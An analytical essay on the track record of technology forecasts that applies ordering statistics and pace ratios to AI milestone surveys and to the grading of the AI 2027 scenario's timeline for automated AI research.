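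Luu's criticism of Kurzweil bears more directly on takeoff. Kurzweil argued that technology helps create better technology, so progress in almost every field would keep accelerating. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu points out that it was actually rising by about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and that the rate of increase was roughly steady or slowing.

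The argument for a fast takeoff has the same structure, with AI helping to build better AI. It is more specific because it includes estimates of how much AI speeds up a particular kind of research and how quickly the returns diminish. Its proponents can learn from Kurzweil to check that the acceleration appears in the measurements before relying on it, and not to round their figures up.

### Forecasts of AI one year ahead

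AI forecasters have a short track record. Epoch AI, working with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, reviewed the forecasts about 2025 that 421 people had made in the AI Digest's survey. Most of the respondents were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
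|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
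| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, but faults in the benchmark may explain the miss. Epoch doubted in its review that faulty questions had held scores down, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that models most often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer might have scored only 84%.

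The revenue forecast was the least accurate. Part of the error came from a starting figure that was several months old. With the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19 billion, which is still far too low. The forecasters also underestimated how soon AI would help people with little training make biological or chemical weapons, and overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

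The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. This is a judgment about the trend, because the panel's longer forecasts haven't come due. It does mean that nobody can correct AI forecasts by assuming that forecasters always expect progress too soon. Kurzweil expected most developments too soon, but these two groups have expected some of the most important ones too late.

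Predicting a year of benchmark scores accurately is also little evidence of being right about superintelligence. In the Epoch survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. The second group was very slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, who expects the transition to take decades, doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to it.

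### Chains and first times

These studies all grade forecasts one by one rather than as a chain, and some graders removed the links on purpose. When a military writer said that a technology might be available by 2020 if a certain line of research succeeded, Kott and Perconti changed this to a plain statement that it would be available by then. If the research failed, they marked the forecast wrong, although the writer had not said what would happen in that case. Mullins's team threw out some causal forecasts as impossible to assess.

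An overall hit rate doesn't show how likely a second step is once the first has happened. Suppose forecasters predict a first and a second step for each of 100 technologies, and 45 predictions of each kind come true. The second steps might all have happened in the 45 technologies where the first did, or in none of them. A 45% hit rate for both steps is therefore consistent with any chance from zero to 100% that the second follows the first. A forecast of the time between milestones depends on that chance and on how long the second step takes. A small, separate body of evidence covers whether forecasters at least get the order right.

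The other difficulty is that AI has never automated its own research. Most of the forecasts that came true described more of something that already existed, such as faster computers, bigger cities or another country with nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate how little a good record on such questions proves about forecasting something unprecedented.

In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues also asked for the probability of a nuclear attack. Nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next twenty-five, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No attack came, so the specialists had the better average score, 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). If a nuclear war had started in the first ten years, Tetlock and colleagues calculated, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. Nobody could have told from the specialists' better record that they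 would have been less prepared for a war. Similarly, someone who gives superintelligence a tiny chance every year will have a nearly perfect score for as long as it doesn't arrive.

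## Do forecasters get the order right when the dates are wrong?

Self-driving cars are a small example of a technology that people expected to arrive in stages. In 2014 SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a scale of driving automation. At level 1 a car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person has to take over when alerted. A level 4 car drives itself within a limited area without needing anyone to take over, and a level 5 car can do this anywhere.

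Companies badly missed their dates for the upper levels of driving automation. In 2016 Ford promised a level 4 ride service for 2021, and Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened on time, and Ford gave up on its self-driving venture in 2022.

The order held up better than the dates, though level 4 reached the public before level 3. Cars with level 1 features went on sale in the 1990s, and cars with level 2 features in the 2010s. Waymo opened driverless level 4 rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, five months before Honda began leasing level 3 cars in Japan.

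Kendall's tau, a statistic from the 1930s, scores an order without using the dates. It compares every event with every other and counts how many pairs came in the expected order:

tau = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Four levels make six pairs. Only one pair, levels 3 and 4, arrived in reverse order, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A perfect order scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and random guesses average 0. The score depends only on order, so it would be the same if every level had arrived twenty years later.

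A good score on so few events could easily be luck. Four events can come in 24 different orders, and four of those have at most one reversed pair, so someone guessing at random would score 0.67 or better one time in six. With three milestones, such as a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, a random guess would get the whole order right one time in six.

SAE had warned that its levels implied no order of arrival on the market. The levels rank cars by how much of the driving they do, not by how hard they are to build. At level 3, a person who has stopped watching the road must be able to take over safely. Waymo could skip that problem because a level 4 car never hands over to a passenger. A superhuman AI researcher can't skip coding in the same way, because coding is part of the definition.

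### Thirty-two AI milestones

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) provides a test with more events. It reports a 2016 survey that asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 things, from winning at poker to proving publishable theorems. In 2023, Alexander judged in *Through a Glass Darkly* which of these had happened and when. The table compares some of his verdicts with the years by which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of success. The Putnam result came after his assessment.

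| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft II | 2021 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | Late 2021 | Not by 2023 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python code from examples | 2026 | 2021 |
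| Transcribe noisy, accented speech | 2026 | 2022 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2025 |

Several of these verdicts depend on how the milestone is worded. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players on the game's European server, but the milestone requires a system to beat the best players at least half the time while playing from a video of the screen. Robots have folded clothes in many demonstrations since 2023, but the milestone also requires them to work as fast as a shop worker. The Putnam result is clearer, because in November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90.

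The expected dates also depend on how the experts' answers are summarized. Asking for the probability by a given year usually produced later dates than asking for the year directly. Grace and colleagues averaged the two and published 2026 as the forecast for the school essay, which makes the essay three years early. Alexander uses a different summary, by which the experts got the year exactly right.

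Alexander didn't score the order, so the following figures are the writer's own. They use his dates and the expected years in the table's source, which Levermore (2023) lists in full. By 2023 AI had reached 11 of the milestones, which make 55 pairs. In 26 of these, both milestones had the same expected year or the same actual year, which leaves 29 that can test the order. Of those, 19 came in the expected order and 10 in reverse, for a score of 0.31. (Statisticians call the version that drops ties Goodman and Kruskal's gamma.)

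That modest score depends on one milestone. The experts expected poker to come first, and it did, which accounts for 10 of the 19 correct pairs. Without poker, they got 9 pairs right and 10 wrong.

Counting only the milestones that AI has reached would also hide the biggest mistakes. If AI can write a school essay but can't yet fold laundry, we already know that the essay came first. Including pairs with one reached and one unreached milestone adds 172 comparisons, of which 116 are in the expected order. That brings the total to 135 out of 201, or 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the score to 0.34.

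The experts were best at identifying the tasks that were very far off. Four milestones that they put at least twenty years away, including the Putnam competition and a bestselling novel, account for 44 of the correctly ordered pairs. Among the tasks they expected within about ten years, only 58% of the pairs were in the right order. AI has also matched the Putnam's best students about 25 years earlier than the experts forecast, so even that milestone no longer looks like a success.

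Levermore, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, tested the same thing differently. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the experts' forecasts of which milestones AI would reach by February 2023. Randomly swapping the forecasts between milestones worsened the score to 0.31, which was more than making every forecast 1.5 times longer (0.27) or shorter (0.29) did. This suggests that the experts knew something about which tasks would come first. But he tried only one random shuffle, and another might have given a noticeably different score.

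The errors also came in clusters. Of the 56 reversals between reached and unreached milestones, 37 involve laundry or one of four game-playing tasks that the experts had expected too soon. Levermore likewise judged that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. One wrong belief about robots can misplace a whole group of milestones, so the 201 pairs provide much less evidence than 201 independent tests would.

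One disputed verdict can also change the score. *atari early*, a post about the survey, treats the milestone of beating professional testers at every Atari game as probably met in 2020, but Alexander and Levermore both count it as unmet. If the post is right, the score falls from 0.34 to 0.27.

A repeat of the survey in 2022 went worse. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks that experts expected soonest and those that AI actually did soonest. The respondents expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019. They expected five other milestones to take four to ten years, but Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT met them three months after the survey closed. However, the respondents had moved the forecast for the Putnam competition from 2051 to 2027, which was nearly right.

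Together, the surveys give only weak evidence that forecasters know the order when they don't know the dates. They also cover mostly separate tasks, whereas in a phased forecast reaching one milestone is supposed to help bring about the next, which could make the order easier to predict.

### Every task before every job

On the later milestones, the 2016 answers contain an order that makes no sense. One group of respondents said when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another said when machines could do every job, and first gave dates for a few particular jobs. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives these medians for an even chance:

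| Milestone | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 40 |
| Machines can do an AI researcher's job | 50 |
| Machines can do every job | 90 |

The median forecasts have machines beating people at every task ten years before they can do AI research, though a machine that beats people at every task can surely do AI research. This reverses the central order of a phased forecast, in which AI takes over its own research before it surpasses people at everything else.

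Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because the definitions concern what machines could do, not whether employers use them. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the contradictory answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found the same reversal between tasks and jobs in 2022 and 2023, and they don't know what causes it. The reversal appeared again in a fourth survey of researchers, conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042 and to be able to do every job by 2098.

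These surveys therefore can't settle which phase comes first. A forecaster who wants to be scored on order should date every milestone herself, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, so that the dates have to be consistent with each other.

### Japan's national surveys

The Japanese government has run a larger exercise since 1971. About every five years, it asks experts when hundreds of technologies will arrive. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had at least partly come true by the time of the ninth.

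Many of the topics counted as realised came true only partly. Assessors checked each survey about twenty years after it took place. Between the first survey and the fifth, the share of topics that had fully come true fell from 28% to 10%, while the share that had partly come true rose from 36% to 58%, according to *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a report by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所. The same institute's later assessment, *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), again found that about 70% of topics from the surveys of the 1990s were at least partly realised.

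Nobody can calculate tau from these assessments, because the assessors didn't compare expected years with actual ones; they also often found it hard to say exactly when something had arrived. But Yokoo notes that topics the experts expected early generally came true more often than topics they expected late. So the experts had some sense of the order, though perhaps only because the early topics included technologies that engineers had nearly finished.

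Forecasts for individual topics erred in both directions. In each survey, experts pushed back the date for a way to stop cancer from spreading. The sixth survey put the cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015, shortly before scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997. The Delphi method may encourage misses like this because it reports the median and draws people towards it. A few experts who see a breakthrough coming therefore have little effect on the result.

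Some steps never came. In 1992 the experts expected a digital telephone network called ISDN to link almost every country by 2004, but other technologies made it unnecessary. Tau can't distinguish a step that never comes from one that is late. A forecaster of superintelligence could likewise predict a stage of AI development that companies then bypass.

### A sequence that has happened many times

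Demographers have a stronger case for predicting stages without dates, because they have seen the same stages recur in many countries. In the demographic transition, a country starts with high birth and death rates. Death rates fall first, so the population grows quickly, and then birth rates fall and growth slows. The American demographers Warren Thompson and Frank Notestein set out the idea between 1929 and 1945, when much of the world had barely begun the transition.

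Most countries have since followed this order at very different speeds. The research site Our World in Data calculates that the average number of children per woman in Britain took 95 years to fall from more than six to fewer than three, from 1815 to 1910. In Iran the same fall took ten years, from 1986 to 1996. Someone who had used Britain to forecast Iran would have predicted the right direction but expected the fall to take more than nine times as long as it did.

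The order has exceptions. In France, birth rates began to fall in the late 18th century, at about the same time as death rates and long before they did in most of Europe. In the original theory, births and deaths end up roughly in balance, but in many rich countries women now have too few children to replace the population. So even here, demographers predicted the middle of the sequence better than its end.

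The demographic transition is the best of these cases for trusting a forecast's order more than its dates. But it is a poor match for takeoff, because demographers based their stages on countries that had already gone through some of them.

### Why dates slip

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, a well-documented bias called the planning fallacy. In one of five studies published in 1994, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days and actually needed more than 55. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even when asked how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, they estimated only 49 days on average.

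When the psychologists asked other students to think aloud while predicting, the students mostly described the steps they planned to take and rarely mentioned how earlier projects had gone. The bias disappeared when the researchers had students recall similar tasks and connect them to the one at hand. A scenario writer who works forward month by month is reasoning in much the same way as the first group, and can expect the same error unless they correct the dates using evidence from outside the story.

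AI milestones since 2019 don't fit this pattern. In Alexander's comparison, the 2022 respondents predicted dates that were too late for all nine milestones that AI had reached, while the 2016 respondents had erred about equally in both directions. Buehler and his colleagues found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take but overestimate how long other people's will. This could plausibly explain why the AI milestones differ, since Ford and Musk were predicting their own projects and most of the surveyed researchers were predicting somebody else's. Nobody has tested this explanation on forecasts of AI.

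Alexander suspects that people give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. Over the six years from 2016 to 2022, the median milestone date moved three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same wait. Sarma and colleagues mention a similar pattern in a small dataset of older predictions, many of which put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they were made. The latest surveys depart from this pattern. Portfolio reports that the expected date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one, so the wait shrank from 45 years to 18.

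A forecaster can't correct predicted AI dates by always adding a few years. Adding time makes more sense when a company announces its own product than when outside researchers estimate what the whole field will do.

### Feasible, but when and for what?

In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser writes that futurists have been much better than educated opinion at judging what will become technically possible, but often too optimistic about when. He also thinks they have shown little ability to predict which inventions will sell or how technology will change society in the long run. He describes these views as impressions he formed while looking up old predictions and reading histories of invention, and wishes somebody would do a systematic survey.

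The first part of this is plausible but hard to test, because a missed date can't refute a claim that something is possible. For technologies that nobody has yet built or ruled out, Muehlhauser looks at which way expert opinion is moving. He therefore counts the long rise in the number of people who think human-level AI is possible as evidence that early believers such as Alan Turing were right. That is reasonable, but expert opinion can also move towards a mistaken view.

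Other records partly support his view. Many forecasts in Mullins's study were right about the event but wrong about the year. The Delphi topics also did fairly well if partial success counts. His claim about optimistic dates fits Ford and Musk but not the 2022 survey of AI researchers.

His doubts about social consequences matter most for the later phases. A reader replying to his note cited airships, which people imagined in the 17th century, first flew in the 19th and mass-produced around the First World War. The reader said almost everyone who predicted how airships would change war and travel was wrong. Similarly, a forecaster could be right that automated coding leads to automated research and then superintelligence, but wrong about how governments respond, who controls the systems and what they are used for.

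## How have the AI scenarios fared, and is a late forecast a wrong one?

Almost all of Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* can now be checked against events. He published it in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. In April 2025, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed the exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, which the scenario had placed in mid-2024. AI first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022 rather than 2025. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that Kokotajlo expected didn't happen.

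Both misdated events happened more than a year earlier than predicted, so scenario writers don't always expect events too soon. The propaganda prediction was wrong in a different way, because changing the dates wouldn't correct it.

Alexander's verdict is generous, and he wasn't neutral. He was introducing *AI 2027*, which he had helped write, and the earlier scenario's success was a reason to read the new one. He also didn't check each prediction, so his review gives no hit rate. It does show that someone writing in 2021 could produce what Alexander calls a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the next few years.

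### Grading a scenario that is running late

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it contains many numbers. The first outside check, a forum post titled *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that nearly everything the scenario had scheduled for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and estimated that reality was about a month behind the scenario.

The AI Futures Project's method is to write a detailed path, wait a while, and then check whether events are roughly following it or taking a different one. If events are following it, the forecasters estimate the pace ratio and speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

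A pace ratio divides the time a development took in the scenario by the time it took in reality. OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, between two and three months later. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after about six months. The ratio is therefore roughly 40%, close to the 44% that Lifland later quoted from the project's grading.

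The project published its first full grading in February 2026. The measures disagreed a great deal:

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 44% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
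| METR's coding time horizon (80% reliability) | A typical path from the 2025 model | Almost the same | 104% |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising from the April 2025 level | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it was in April | 17% |

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench suggested that a perfect programmer might have scored only about 84%, so the scenario's 85% may have been impossible to reach without cheating. The time-horizon result depends on which forecast line one compares it with. The pace was 66% when measured against the graph that the AI Futures Project originally shared, which contained an error.

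The project put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, averaging within categories first and then across them. Taking the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The project didn't want one topic to dominate, and it was less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI could do with it.

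That is a sensible reason, but the choice matters. Suppose the seven computing predictions were all exactly on pace. For the 15 to average 75%, the other eight would have to average

(15 × 0.75 − 7 × 1) / 8 ≈ 53%

So the same grades could support a headline of 53%, 65%, 75% or 84%, depending on how much weight computing power gets.

The project judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI agents that book travel or order food did appear in 2025, and few people used them. Coding agents caught on quickly, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year by September. But some correct predictions were easy. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains its model on a written specification of how to behave, and the project admits that companies were already doing this in April 2025.

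Other verdicts were hard to reach. The project judged that the race between American companies was closer than in the story, but didn't name the leader. A reader asked how the forecasters could grade themselves on a lead without saying who held it.

### The August regrade

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise reflected real changes, since revenue had kept growing and by spring the leading companies' valuations were close to the $1 trillion in the scenario.

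But the project had also changed the test. It dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among the worst results, and the late-2025 computing predictions, which were among the better ones. It stopped grading the computing budget of China's leading company because it had too little data. It also began estimating the research speed-up separately for AI systems that companies had released and those they were still using only internally.

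Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but it means that the difference between 65% and 75% doesn't by itself show that progress accelerated. The forecasters also had few benchmark predictions to replace the old ones, because many of the tests they now consider important didn't exist when they wrote the scenario.

The project said its biggest error was its forecast of public concern about AI. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. The forecasters wondered whether they should have chosen a different survey, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but a forecaster who replaces a measure after failing on it should still record the failure.

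### The moving medians

The authors' own forecasts changed over the same period. The table gives their medians for artificial general intelligence, which in recent years they have defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The dates up to January 2026 come from a history the AI Futures Project compiled. The April 2026 dates are approximate, because the project said only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

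| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

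The older entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2018 figure is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave of human-level AI by 2040, and other early entries are answers to slightly different questions.

Lifland moved his forecast later in July 2025, partly because he had corrected the team's timelines model and partly because of a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. He moved it later again in November because of the new model. In the spring of 2026, both men moved their dates earlier, mainly because of AI's progress at coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter still by August.

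Over the first year, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved back by about a year. It was a little over three years away in April 2025, if "2028" means the middle of that year, and still a little over three years away in April 2026. Lifland's forecast went from about six years away to about seven. A sceptic who had said in 2025 that superintelligence would always be three years away would have had no reason to change her mind.

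Some of this drift was unavoidable, since a median forecast moves later whenever time passes without the event. But newspapers made it look much larger. In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and other outlets followed. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that fully automated coding was now expected in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

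Kokotajlo's median for general intelligence had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but a reader of the coverage would conclude that he had added about seven. Several outlets had compared an old mode with a new median. They had also attributed the dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, though the site displayed results for Lifland's settings by default. Those dates weren't strictly medians either. They came from running the model once with every input at its median, which can give a different date from the median of thousands of runs.

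The site did explain whose settings it was showing. The AI Futures Project changed the default to Kokotajlo's anyway.

### "In 2027 after all"

Ten months later, on 10 November 2026, the project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The title was more definite than the forecasts inside. They called a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 likely, and gave chances of between 35% and 65% that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The project had earlier complained when newspapers turned a most likely year into a firm prediction, but its own title encouraged the same misreading.

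The main new evidence was METR's report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It relied on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, which would mean AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues used that figure to put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

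The conclusion is sensitive to the choice of data and method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and that the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration never happened, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

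As a rough calculation, using 1.4 instead of 1.9 and keeping the 80% share would mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3. If half of progress normally comes from software, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in 2025, software research would be going about 1.6 times as fast as without AI, compared with 1.9 times by the end of 2026 in *AI 2027*. The choice of which models to include could therefore determine whether reality appears to be ahead of the scenario or behind it.

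Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even to the evaluators who saw it. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones thought the report "is missing too much". McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

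Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of turning the evidence into a date for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
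| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods broadly agree, but they all rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in that data could skew several of their results at once. The last method also keeps only the model runs that match the new evidence. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, so this method trusts a small and unusual part of a model that the new evidence has just called into question. The forecasters say they don't yet know why the model was wrong.

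That 4% deserves as much attention as the earlier delays. If METR is right, the 2025 scenario was closer on this point than the revised forecasts, despite a year of work on them. The blogger thezvi thought many people now changing their minds should have done so months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put its own speed-up at 1.5 or more in the documentation for its model Opus 5.5.

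### How to excuse any delay

The AI Futures Project says on the scenario's front page that its goal is predictive accuracy, so it is fair to ask what would prove the scenario wrong. Rescaling doesn't provide an answer. For any delay, however long, some pace ratio fits it. The project treats takeoff in the story as starting 21 months after publication and lasting 12:

| If takeoff hasn't started by the end of | Pace ratio is at most | Takeoff then lasts at least |
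|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 64% | 19 months |
| 2029 | 37% | 33 months |
| 2034 | 18% | 67 months |

Someone could keep filling in rows for the rest of the century and describe each as *AI 2027* running slowly. The method includes checking whether events are going in a different direction, but it doesn't specify what would count as a different direction.

A stretched scenario makes one claim that could be false, which is that all its trends move at the same fraction of their original pace. In February 2026, research speed-up was at 17% of that pace, valuation at 44% and time horizons at 104%. These figures can be averaged, but no single ratio would make the scenario right about all three at once.

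Forecasters who predict phases should state in advance what would count as failure. One failure would be events coming in the wrong order, excluding any order that follows from the definitions. Another would be a gap between milestones that falls outside its published interval. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the gap between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher ends at one year. If they left a 10% chance of a longer gap and a critic gave that 60%, a two-year gap would favour the critic by six to one, which would be considerable evidence for her view, though not proof. The forecasters would also have to say beforehand whether a pace ratio of 65% stretches their one year to 18 months, because otherwise they could decide after seeing the result.

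A forecast can also fail because a phase never happens. This is harder to judge, since a missing phase might only be late. A workable rule is to call a phase skipped once the phases forecast to follow it have arrived.

Finally, the forecasters should set a date after which they would give up the account instead of pushing its dates back again. Their published ranges don't supply a useful one. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of a superhuman coder extended beyond 2050, so on that interval alone he could wait another quarter of a century without being clearly wrong.

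### Has China woken up?

In the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government pools its AI companies' research and makes computing power a national priority. In August 2026 the forecasters said that, as far as they could tell, this hadn't happened, and that they would probably have heard if it had. Some of the background was accurate. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's best, and one analysis estimated the real gap at about seven months.

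At that point, the missing phase, China's awakening, was only late. The scenario placed it in mid-2026, about 15 months after publication. If events move at 75% of the predicted pace, those 15 months become 20, and the phase moves to December 2026. At 65%, it moves to March 2027. A forecaster using the stretched schedule could reasonably ask critics to wait.

The November update weakens that excuse. If AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the story, then by that measure reality has reached the story's April 2027. By then in the story, China has pooled its companies and stolen OpenBrain's best model. In November, Lifland and colleagues still described such a theft as something China could probably do once a superhuman AI researcher existed. Unless China had secretly done both, neither event had happened, though the story puts both before this much acceleration. The forecasters can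 say that the scenario is running slowly, which gives China more time, or that the acceleration is ahead of schedule, but they can't use both claims to defend the same sequence.

This failure doesn't affect the technical phases, because AI can automate coding and research whether or not Beijing reorganises its companies. It does affect the branch point, where OpenBrain's committee is tempted to race because a Chinese rival with a stolen model is two months behind. Without the theft, the pressure to race would most likely have to come from American competitors, which are closer to the leader than the story assumed. Washington could in principle order those companies, unlike a Chinese one, to slow down together.

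The misses on propaganda, public concern and China all involve how people and governments react to AI. Chip controls are a partial exception, since Kokotajlo foresaw them and was wrong only about the date. In December 2025 he still expected "basically the same sequence of events", but that claim was too strong for the political developments.

### A wrong starting point

The forecasters later lowered their early-2025 estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. This case is harder to judge because they were wrong about the present rather than the future, so the error doesn't meet any of the failure conditions above.

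The mistake still matters, because shifting the later dates gives a very different result from stretching them. If reality is simply eight months behind, not reaching April's assumed level until December, takeoff moves from the start of 2027 to about September 2027. If research speed-up is instead advancing at 17% of the predicted pace, the 21 months before takeoff become more than ten years, and takeoff begins in 2035.

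A 2026 essay on the *Second Thoughts* blog brought up the 17% figure. It argued that AI's effect on its own development was the most important part of the forecast, and that the overall 65% mostly reflected less relevant things, such as benchmark scores and data centres.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in comments on Second Thoughts. Kokotajlo said that the line had roughly the slope they had expected but started lower, which is very different from progress at 17% of the expected speed. Lifland added that nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the figure is an educated guess. He also wrote that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, but he presumably meant 17% as fast, because he was explaining why the number was so low. They pointed out that revenue was now ahead of the scenario. The essay's author corrected the piece.

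Kokotajlo's defence is arithmetically sound, and METR's report fits it much better than it fits a takeoff in 2035. But the defence depended on the forecasters' own revised guess about early 2025, and anyone can make progress look faster by lowering the estimate of where it started. The revision is respectable because METR's experiment with programmers gave an outside reason for it. A forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing her estimate of the present along with the forecast and counting any later change to that estimate as a separate error.

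The essay still expresses one reservation, about revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $60 billion a year, which is enormous for such a young technology but small compared with what their models' benchmark scores suggest the models should be able to do. The essay interprets this as a sign that businesses find AI hard to use, and that benchmarks miss some of the reasons.

One of his readers went further and argued that *AI 2027* tells two stories. In the first, AI improves more or less normally until early 2027, and in the second, it suddenly takes over most office work. On this view, getting the first right is no evidence for the second.

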